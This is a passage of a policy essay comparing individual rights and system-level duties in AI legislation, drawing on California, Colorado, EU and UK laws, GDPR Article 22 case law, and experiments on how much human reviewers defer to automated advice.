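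Organised groups may supply the votes to pass an individual right. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) has published a manual on the platform work directive, with chapters on turning it into national law and then using its algorithmic management rights. Unions evidently value these rights, but the manual was written after the vote, so it cannot show that their support decided the outcome. A union that could deliver the votes would presumably also want rights of its own, such as to be consulted or to bring cases for its members, and the directive provides for both.

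A scandal seems to explain the French law of 1978 better than sympathetic victims do. The law followed the SAFARI story, although the commission had found few victims. It contained both a flat ban and individual rights, which suggests that the scandal allowed whatever proposals were ready to pass.

In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) argue that European lawmakers use the language of rights as cover for managing systemic risk and keeping institutions stable, a priority they trace to the difficulty of holding many states together. Most scholars instead think a commitment to fundamental rights drives EU technology law. If Mei and Sag are right, these laws keep their structural aim and only their vocabulary is individual. Invoking rights might still help such a law pass by lending it legitimacy, but counting mentions of rights in its preamble would reveal little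 about what the law does.

### What each explanation predicts

The record of bills could contradict any of these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim and culprit | Bills pass after sponsors present injured people, and bills about diffuse harms stall | Bills about diffuse harms pass about as often |
| Existing doctrine | Rights pass where courts already hear similar claims, in wording from older statutes | Legislatures used to individual claims still prefer new kinds of duty |
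| Limited powers | EU laws rely on individual rights more than laws from legislatures with general powers do | Both kinds of legislature choose rights equally often |
| Low early cost | Companies fight audits and assessments harder than rights to request review | Companies accept assessments in order to avoid individual rights |
| Copying | The first law's form predicts the form of later ones, with shared wording | Legislatures that read each other's laws choose different forms |
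| Organised groups | Rights pass where unions or similar groups campaign for them, and give those groups a role | Rights pass just as often where no such group takes an interest |
| Scandal | Rights and duties both pass soon after an exposure, and neither passes in quiet years | Rights pass steadily in quiet years |
| Rights as cover | Preambles stress rights while the articles mostly regulate risk | The articles give people claims that they can enforce |

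Several explanations could be true together, but some of them conflict on particular points. For example, the right to sue is among the most familiar things a legislature can grant, but deployers also have the most reason to fear it. If legislatures keep human review but remove the right to sue, the cost to deployers probably matters more than familiarity.

### Whom does the individual form suit?

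If companies resist individual rights less, critics may suspect that such rights serve the companies. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, make a similar argument about blame. Chatbot companies tell users to check the answers, and proposals for carbon labels would leave users to pick the less wasteful product. They argue that public debate has limited room, so talk of personal responsibility crowds out demands for regulation. They cite a philosopher's example of the campaign against slavery, which achieved more by demanding abolition than by asking people to free slaves.

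Unlike blame, a legal right obliges the deployer to respond. But the right still relies on the affected person to complain, and a company can point to its complaints desk when somebody demands more. Kelemen worried about politics more generally, and expected that framing policies as rights would make it harder to pursue broad public interests that conflict with individual rights.

System-level measures could crowd out stronger protection too. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and published plans may build public trust before people have a way to challenge decisions, and that legislators may then see no need to act. They have not shown that this happens, and they propose tracking whether officials cite the plan as a reason to wait.

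Scholars of legal mobilisation, who study how movements use the law, reply that rights can bring people together. In *Rights at Work* (1994), McCann examined more than a dozen American campaigns for pay equity, the principle that work done mostly by women should earn as much as comparable work done mostly by men. Drawing on over 140 interviews with union and feminist activists, McCann found that legal claims gave activists a language for defining and advancing their cause, even where courts failed to correct the discrimination. The claims helped most while activists were still building the movement. Equal pay claims brought against Glasgow's council from 2005 also ran alongside union organising, and in October 2018 more than 8,000 of the council's low-paid women workers went on strike for two days.

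This gives activists a reason of their own to ask for an individual right, even when their concern is structural. The choice is risky, though. In *We are Exercising our Citizen's Right to Enforce it*, Melo lists the difficulties of litigation for a movement: it is slow and expensive, legal language rarely fits social problems, and courts have little power to enforce a victory.

Pay equity campaigners also had the advantage of a shared employer and often a shared union. Many people affected by AI have neither, and those refused by the same program in different towns may never meet. The platform work directive tries to make up for this among couriers and drivers, who have no common workplace. It requires platforms to give them a private channel for talking to one another, and it allows representatives to bring cases on behalf of several people at once, in line with national law.

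## Do the laws that passed and failed bear this out?

No legislature has voted on two otherwise similar bills, one built on individual rights and the other on system-level duties. The next best comparison is between successive versions of one law, since the changes show what its sponsors thought they could give up or had to add. California, Colorado and the EU have all produced such versions, as well as several laws that fit the claim badly.

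| Measure | Concern behind it | Legal form | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 7 | Software managing workers without human control | Notice to all affected workers, human review, access to data | Veto, October 2025 |
| California SB 947 | The same | Human check on dismissals and discipline, notice afterwards | Law, September 2026 |
| California AB 2656 | AI doing public employees' work | Advance notice to unions | Veto, September 2026 |
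| California SB 928 and AB 2148 | AI replacing university and school staff | Bans on replacement | Law, September 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophes involving the most advanced AI models | Safety duties on developers | Veto, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | The same | Lighter safety and disclosure duties | Law, September 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act | Discrimination by automated systems | System-level duties and individual rights | Law, May 2024; replaced in 2026 |
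| Colorado's 2026 law | Automated decisions that people cannot understand or correct | Mainly notice, explanation, correction and human review | Law, 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Safety and fundamental rights | Product safety duties, with some individual rights added later | Law, 2024 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Victims who cannot prove fault | Easier claims for compensation | Withdrawal, 2025 |

### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

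Senator Jerry McNerney wrote two bills on software that manages workers, SB 7 in 2025 and SB 947 in 2026, and the state's union federation sponsored both. The concern behind them was partly individual and partly structural. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 947* (2026), reproduces McNerney's argument for the second bill, in which he warned that machines could unjustly or illegally harm workers' livelihoods and said that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around".

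The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have given employers some duties to the whole workforce. At least 30 days before introducing a system, an employer would have had to tell every worker likely to be directly affected what kinds of decision it influenced, what data it used and who had made it. Employers would also have had to keep a current list of their systems and tell job applicants about any they used in hiring. These transparency duties would have applied even if the employer never disciplined anyone.

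Under SB 7, an employer also could not rely on software alone to discipline, dismiss or "deactivate" a worker (cut off access to the app that supplies the work). If the decision rested mainly on software, a human had to review the output and gather other relevant information. The worker could then ask for a copy of up to a year of the data behind the decision. The bill also barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input for automated decisions about workers.

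Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, printed in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he accepted that unregulated systems can harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover "even the most innocuous tools". He also defended customer ratings as a way to reward good employees. On dismissals, he pointed to forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency that would help workers understand how automated systems use their data, and he proposed seeing how well those rules work before passing more laws. His main objection was therefore to the duties owed to everyone, and he used an existing set of individual rights as a reason not to add new ones.

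McNerney came back with a narrower bill, SB 947. According to the committee's analysis, it left out the advance notices and the notices to job applicants, and it dropped the ban on customer ratings in direct response to the veto. This comes close to supporting the second claim, because it shows legislators giving up transparency duties to get a law signed. But they narrowed the bill's scope as well as changing its form, and they were trying to win over one governor rather than a majority of legislators.

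They gave up individual rights too. An early version of SB 947 let workers sue for damages, which the final version of SB 7 did not. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that this right was removed, and that later cuts changed "worker" to "employee" and replaced the copy of a worker's data with a description of it. The change to "employee" leaves out independent contractors, whom SB 7 had covered. Uber and Lyft were among the registered opponents, but the documents don't show that they secured this change.

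The law that Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is nonetheless firmer than SB 7 in one respect. SB 7 required the human reviewer to look for other information, "if any", while SB 947 forbids the employer to use the software's output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Once somebody has shown that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not mainly rely on the software. However, the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, whereas the June version of the bill required an independent investigation.

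This duty to corroborate doesn't depend on a complaint, and the courts read Article 22 of the GDPR the same way. The worker is entitled only to a notice, a contact person and, on request, a description of the data. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, which carries a penalty of $500 per violation and takes effect in July 2027.

The removal of the right to sue suggests that the cost to deployers mattered more than the familiarity of such lawsuits. Business groups had warned that any misstep under SB 947 would bring costly litigation. But Newsom did sign a bill with a right to sue in October 2025. SB 243 lets people injured by a companion chatbot sue its operator. Parents of teenagers who had died by suicide campaigned for rules on such chatbots, and their stories are far more powerful than that of an employee who never learned why software gave her a low rating.

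The final votes make it hard to credit SB 947's success to its individual form. According to the California Legislature's *SB 7*, that bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 45 to 17. SB 947 passed them by 28 to 10 and 53 to 14. Legislators were willing to pass either version, but the governor changed position, and by then he had political reasons to do so. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that union leaders had told Newsom that nine AI bills would affect their support for any presidential run. Newsom signed seven of them. The bill's text became narrower at the same time as the election calendar changed, and either may have made signing easier.

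### Keeping people in their jobs

Laws from the same month come closer to the structural concern than SB 947 does. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that prohibits California State University from replacing its faculty with AI (SB 928) and one that requires public school employees and contractors to be people (AB 2148). A third keeps clinical decisions with licensed health professionals rather than AI. These limits apply even if no one has lost a benefit or received a bad grade. A state that cannot replace its lecturers with software still depends on them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode this kind of dependence.

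A law that uses financial incentives also passed. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes tax credits for local news outlets of $20,000 for each of the first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each additional one. An outlet that replaces its reporters with software loses the credits. The law makes human work cheaper relative to software without creating an individual right or prohibiting anything.

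These measures undermine the idea that legislatures act on a worry about human participation only after it becomes an individual claim. They fit the explanation based on organised groups, because unions of faculty, teachers and nurses sponsored the three limits. They also cover only a few occupations. Nothing in this package resembles a general ban on employers replacing people with AI, which would face very different opposition.

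On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom rejected some union bills, including one that would have created a collective right and one that would have created an individual right. The first would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before developing, buying or requiring generative AI for work that their members do, according to CalMatters' *AB 2656* (2026). The second would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. Newsom had approved bans on replacement earlier in the month.

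### Duties that give the public no claim

California's legislation on advanced AI models followed much the same sequence as the workplace bills, but individual rights were not central to it. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the models down. Legal Dive reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill, and that a former Intel executive said developers did not want responsibility for uses they could not control. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost rather than for the risks of their uses.

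A year later Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it lets the attorney general seek penalties. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Employer Guide to California's New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026* notes that the law also protects whistleblowers. Employees who report dangers therefore get an individual claim, but members of the public do not.

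System-level duties can pass, then. The sponsors of SB 1047 had to make them less demanding, but did not have to turn them into rights for affected people. With both SB 1047 and SB 7, a veto led to a narrower bill, which the same governor signed within a year or so. If narrowing a bill is what gets it signed, individual rights may do well mainly because they tend to be narrow.

SB 53 is less useful as evidence about structural concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call most such events accidents or misuse. An economy that gradually stopped needing people would not meet the definition, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

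### Colorado keeps the rights and drops the duties

Colorado offers the best support for the claim that individual rights are easier to enact. The state's AI Act of May 2024 included both structural duties and individual rights, and the evidence is in which provisions survived. The act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, which help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess the systems' impact at least once a year. A person who received an adverse decision could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

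Governor Jared Polis signed the act with open reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. He objected in particular that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, whereas discrimination law generally focuses on intentional conduct. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026. In 2026 it replaced the act with a law on automated decision-making technology, and the attorney general's office was still writing rules for that law late in the year.

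The replacement dropped the general duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, but kept notice, explanation, correction and human review. The same legislature, dealing with the same problem, removed most of the system-level duties and kept the individual rights. This would be expected if companies fight assessments harder than they fight rights that people must invoke. Neither law let consumers sue, so the rights that lasted were also inexpensive for companies.

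Two facts weaken the inference. Colorado had already passed the system-level duties in 2024, so their form did not stop them from becoming law. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws also singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and the duty of care was meant to prevent that discrimination. Legislators who wanted to avoid a conflict with the federal government therefore had reason to remove the duty even if they did not object to impact assessments themselves.

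Colorado's 2024 act is also a poor example of reframing. Its sponsors were concerned about discrimination, which in Smuha's terms is an individual and collective harm as well as a societal one. They did not start with a worry that human decision-makers were disappearing and turn it into a right to appeal.

### The AI Act acquires some rights

In Europe the sequence was reversed. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have regulated AI much as the EU regulates machinery or toys. It would have required whoever put a high-risk system on the market to manage its risks, document it, design it so that people could oversee it, and show that it met the requirements. Most of the proposal rested on the EU's power to build a single market. That power supported a long list of duties on companies, which counts against the idea that the EU's limited powers push it towards individual rights.

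The proposal gave affected people almost no rights to invoke. The Commission argued that records and strong supervision would make redress possible under other laws. In June 2021 the EU's data protection regulators urged legislators to add rights and remedies for individuals, and civil society groups made similar demands. National governments agreed on a version in December 2022 that let people complain to regulators but gave them no right to an explanation. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 added rights to complain, to go to court over a regulator's decision or inaction, and to have certain decisions explained.

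The final act of 2024 contains the complaint and explanation rights but not the Parliament's special route to court. Governments had agreed on a text without the explanation right, so they evidently did not need it to support the law. It may have helped the Parliament's negotiators win support for the final compromise, but the Parliament had approved its own version by 499 votes to 28, so the law could have lost many supporters there and still passed. The rights look more like something the Parliament wanted for their own sake than something necessary to pass the law.

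The complaint right is also less individual than it sounds. Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the act may complain, even if no system has ever made a decision about them. A resident of Trelleborg who never applied for aid could complain if the city's program fell under the act and broke its rules. But the resident could not demand a particular remedy, and the act does not forbid a city to employ fewer caseworkers.

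Negotiators added system-level duties at the same time. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the act defines to include harm to society as a whole. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models in late 2023, but the duties passed. They give affected individuals no matching claim, which suggests that a law about society-wide harm can pass without taking the form of individual rights.

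The AI Liability Directive, a proposal that consisted of individual claims, did fail. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people who had suffered damage from AI and could not prove what had gone wrong inside the system. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output unless the company disproved it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

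This failure is stronger evidence about costly claims than about individual claims in general. The directive would have exposed companies to more lawsuits. The EU had also adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which made clear that its rules on defective products cover software. Those rules dated from 1985, so a familiar claim passed while a new one stalled, as the explanation based on existing doctrine would predict. Opponents could then argue that the revised rules made the stalled directive unnecessary.

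### A turn towards risk

Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that policymakers in several countries had turned to risk regulation for AI. This approach treats a technology's harms as risks that organisations assess and reduce in advance, through tools such as impact assessments, audits and internal controls. The EU's draft AI Act was a leading example. Later laws, including SB 53 and the systemic-risk duties, support her argument.

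If Kaminski is right, the sequence from structural concern to individual right fits data protection law better than it fits the newer AI laws, and much of the most important legislation now does not answer worries about AI with individual rights. Colorado later moved back towards such rights, so the shift away from them is incomplete.

Kaminski argues that risk regulation has its own limits and does not fix everything that individual rights miss. It works best on measurable harms and handles contested values such as dignity and autonomy badly. It tends to start from the premise that an organisation will use the technology, and to focus on making that use safer rather than on whether to use it at all. It also often does little for a particular person who has been harmed.

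A city could comply with such a law without addressing the complaint about Trelleborg. Its staff could measure how often the program makes mistakes, check whether it treats immigrants differently and file the results every year, yet they might never consider whether people in the office should still decide claims. System-level duties can therefore leave out structural concerns, as critics say individual rights do, because the people who draft an assessment choose which effects it must cover.

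### How long the rights last

A right that passes easily is worth less if legislators later remove it easily. Article 22 has recently faced this test in both the EU and Britain. In November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would, among other things, limit access requests and rewrite Article 22. It would replace the wording about a right "not to be subject to" a decision with a statement that a deployer may fully automate a significant decision only under a contract, with legal authorisation or with explicit consent.

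The change would partly favour the structural reading, because the rule would apply directly to the deployer, ending the argument over whether somebody has to invoke it. But the Commission also wanted to loosen the exception for contracts, which applies when automation is "necessary" for the contract. Companies whose staff could decide the case have had trouble meeting that condition. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a human could have made the decision. A bank could then let go of its loan officers without losing the exception, whereas the current wording gives it some reason to keep them.

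During 2026, national governments negotiating in the Council removed the rewrite from their drafts. Both the Council and the Parliament must agree to any change to the article, so this doesn't settle the matter. It does suggest that governments saw little to gain from reopening a right that had existed in some form since 1995. The Commission's November 2025 proposals also included postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so system-level duties were under pressure too.

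Britain went further. It had kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. A Conservative government proposed to replace the article, but its bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Labour government that followed passed much the same change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new Articles 22A to 22D came into force in February 2026.

British deployers can now automate most significant decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, where before they needed a contract, consent or specific legal authority. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In return, deployers must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

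So Britain kept the individual claims but gave up most of the prohibition, much as Colorado kept the rights in its law and dropped most of the duties. An office can now automate decisions first and keep staff only for people who object. Anyone who receives an automated decision can still ask for a human, but the public has lost much of the assurance that a human was involved from the start.

France's 1978 ban on court rulings based on automated personality profiles is a counterexample. It still binds courts, although its wording has changed. Perhaps such bans last longer when they apply to courts, which do not lobby to automate their work, than when they apply to companies, which could save money by automating.

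### Reading causes from a few famous laws

The cases rule out the simplest versions of the argument. Legislators can pass measures against society-wide harm without giving affected people a legal claim, as they did with SB 53 and the systemic-risk duties, and a proposal that includes such a claim can still fail, as the AI Liability Directive did. But we can't use these cases to measure how much the individual form helps, because they drew attention for being first, large or controversial, and the sample leaves out bills that failed in committee with little notice.

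The ten cases in the table are also not independent of one another, because six are decisions by Governor Newsom, whose ambitions could have influenced them all. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, counted six major technology bills that he vetoed in the 2025 session alone. A different governor might have signed SB 7, and there would then be no comparison with SB 947.

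The veto message and the committee's analysis are better evidence than the outcomes because they give reasons. They show that Newsom objected to broad notification duties and that the next bill omitted them. But politicians do not always state their real reasons, and a governor who wanted to please employers would have had a strong incentive to complain about drafting. It is also unclear from the message whether Newsom objected to duties owed to the whole workforce or only to duties that covered too many harmless tools.

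Testing whether form or breadth matters more would require comparing cases such as a narrow system-level duty and a sweeping individual right before the same legislature. California passed narrow, structural bans on replacing lecturers and school staff, while the AI Liability Directive, which was individual in form and fairly broad, failed. Both results fit the idea that breadth matters more than form, but the comparison is weak because unions backed the California bans and the directive was considered in Brussels.

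A proper study would start from every AI bill that legislatures considered, not just the well-known ones. American state legislators introduced more than a thousand in 2025, so there are enough to study. Researchers could code each bill for its form, breadth, cost to companies and supporters, and see which of these predict passage. This would not settle the question, because sponsors choose a bill's form with the expected opposition in mind. If they turn to individual rights when they expect a hard fight, rights bills will fail fairly often and seem less likely to pass than they would be against the same opposition as other bills. Early drafts and sponsors' correspondence would show whether sponsors did this, but legislatures are least likely to publish those documents.

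## Does a right to human review keep people in control?

Britain and Colorado both kept human review when they repealed other protections against automated decisions, so people's protection now depends heavily on what a reviewer can do. A reviewer who can correct a mistake in one file may have no say over how the office works. Article 22 of the GDPR is useful for examining this difference because European courts have had to decide what it requires of the human involved.

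### The steps of Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies only when there is a decision about a person, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out these three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as *SCHUFA*. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Most online advertising falls outside the article, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

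If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it falls under one of the exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation or explicit consent. A bank would normally try the contract exception. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, so it would normally need a law authorising the decision. Where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the deployer also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

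The article spells out safeguards (the rights to human intervention, to comment and to contest the decision) only for decisions based on a contract or consent. For decisions that a law authorises, it requires "suitable measures", but the CJEU held that these must include the same three rights. Such a law must also oblige the deployer to use sound statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. These duties cover the whole system and apply whether or not anyone asks for a review.

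If an employee takes a meaningful part before the decision, the second condition fails and Article 22 does not apply. The applicant then has no right under the article to have a human review the decision afterwards, even if the employee gave the software's advice a lot of weight.

### When the software only advises

SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it made no decisions, because its customers chose whom to do business with.

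If the court had accepted this, OQ would have been stuck between SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked but said it decided nothing, and the lender, which had made the decision but generally would not know how the score worked. The CJEU avoided this by treating the score itself as a decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications. A loan officer's final signature therefore does not take the score outside Article 22.

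This goes some way towards the broad reading of "solely" that Bygrave had wanted. But the facts were extreme, and the court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that turns down seven in ten applicants with low scores cannot be sure whether it is covered. The remedy is also awkward, because if the score is the decision, the right to human intervention seems to be a right against SCHUFA, whose staff can reconsider a score but cannot grant a loan.

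The rule does not cover officials who weigh a recommendation along with other evidence. Britain's replacement for Article 22 treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* shows that anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Deployers are bad at telling whether their own decisions meet this test. Britain's data protection regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, it concluded that many of those automating their recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. If so, their job applicants had rights that nobody told them about. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that European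 regulators have chosen the same subject for joint enforcement in 2027.

Samiul Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) applies an older British rule to officials who do take a meaningful part in decisions. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, a minister had ordered a council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools. He lost, partly because he had never found out whether the council could select pupils for those schools without its teachers' help. Huq argues that an official who leans heavily on AI advice must likewise find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. This duty would be useful because it covers the system as well as the individual decision. But it is weak, because somebody has to bring a legal challenge, and judges step in only when no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative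 law, thinks the test may be too lenient where AI contributes significantly to a decision.

### What a reviewer needs

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether review by two Uber employees counted as human involvement. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers sued. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they were supposed to consider facts besides the software's findings.

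The court found for three of the drivers on this point. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found no examples or figures for drivers whom Uber's team in Cracow had talked to between the first temporary block and the final decision. In WageIndicator's summary of the reasoning, Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

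The other driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which was enough for the court to find real human involvement plausible. An interview is fairly weak evidence of that, because it shows that the driver got to speak but doesn't show that the interviewer was able or willing to depart from the software. A company that wanted to comply as cheaply as possible could add a phone call. The call would still have some value, because a driver can supply facts that the software lacked.

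British parliamentarians have since tried to set out what a human reviewer needs. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) after an inquiry with ten hearings and over 70 written submissions. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough. The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and time to act on that view.

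A score alone does not give the reviewer enough information. The reviewer also has to know why the system flagged the person, and should preferably have information about the person that the system lacked.

Australia's aged care assessors have no authority to change the classification. But an employer can also grant that kind of authority and make it tedious to use. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 described a Home Office tool for immigration enforcement. Officials could reject the tool's recommendation, but this took more work than accepting it because they had to explain only rejections in writing.

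It is harder to make the review independent of the software. California's SB 947 lets a reviewer corroborate the software's output with the same data that produced it, so both could rely on a wrong entry in a worker's record. An office could instead have reviewers decide some cases before seeing the software's recommendation. Those cases would take as much work as they would without the software, so offices are unlikely to do this for more than a sample.

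In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, a commentary on the Dutch regulator's later fine against Uber, the trainer Hennis (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers overrule the system often enough to prove that they can. The check is practical, but how often reviewers should overrule the system depends on how often it is wrong.

### How much people defer

In the best-known survey of the law on this point, from 2022, the American researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. According to Crick's summary of the findings, the policies often assumed that people could do a job that the evidence suggested they could not do reliably. Green also worried that oversight could reassure the public about systems that should not be in use. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

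Experiments since then have mostly supported him. Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) had 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Explaining the software better would not fix that incentive problem.

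Wilson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Washington, ran a similar test in which 528 people chose job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI, and asked them to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors were free to ignore the chatbot, but they scored 73%, against 85% for the rest.

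Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether time pressure or payment changes how AI advice affects people's accuracy. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no assistant, and wrong advice lowered it by 15. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy in later experiments that added time pressure, or payment and feedback for each answer.

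These results are easy to overinterpret. The doctors received bad advice in half their cases, and few offices would keep a system that failed so often. Following a system without much thought may be sensible if it is nearly always right, but an experiment that plants errors makes people who do this look gullible. The problem is also not limited to machines. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice.

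Reviewers can do better when they have their own sources of information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect saw a risk score for each family, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) examined the records and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The staff had not been warned about the fault, but they had spoken to the callers and could look up the family's history. By the court's account, Uber's reviewers had no equivalent sources. The Allegheny evidence comes from one county and from an accident rather than an experiment, but it covers decisions that staff made in their real jobs.

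### Minutes per file

The experiments gave people time to think about each case, and many offices would not. Suppose an office's software issues 1,000 decisions a day, 100 of them wrong. Its three reviewers each have six hours a day for files, which gives them 1,080 minutes in total.

| Minutes per file | Files that three reviewers can check in a day | Reviewers needed to check all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
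| 1 | 1,080 | 3 |
| 5 | 216 | 14 |
| 15 | 72 | 42 |

The office's three reviewers can sign every decision if they spend a minute on each. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, they can check about 7% of the files. Checking them all would take 42 people, which may be more than the office employed before it bought the software.

Something close to the top row has happened, but with faster reviews. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged them as not matching the insurer's rules. At that rate, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours to review, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had built the process to speed up payments.

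Human review can also be judged by how often reviewers overturn the machine. Poland used to sort unemployed people with software into three categories that determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change a person's category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The reasons staff gave for leaving it unchanged included lack of time and fear of trouble with their superiors.

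Reviewers cannot have corrected a larger share of errors than the overturn rate divided by the error rate. If the Polish software was wrong about 5% of people, staff corrected at most 12% of its mistakes, even if every change they made was right. If it was wrong about only 0.5%, they could have corrected every mistake. So the overturn rate shows little about how well review works until somebody measures the error rate separately, for instance by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer.

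Reviewers also introduce new errors. Suppose the 42 careful reviewers catch 80% of the wrong decisions but also reverse 2% of the right ones. If the software gets 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, review leaves 20 of those errors and adds 18 new ones, reducing the total from 100 to 38. If the software improves and gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewers miss two of those and reverse about 20 right decisions, so the office ends up with about 22 errors instead of the 10 it would have had without review.

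Real reviewers would probably become more reluctant to overrule a system as it improved, so they would do less damage by overruling it wrongly, but they would also be doing less overall. If an office keeps reviewers only because they make its decisions more accurate, it will eventually have a good reason to let them go.

### Why not ask for a better machine?

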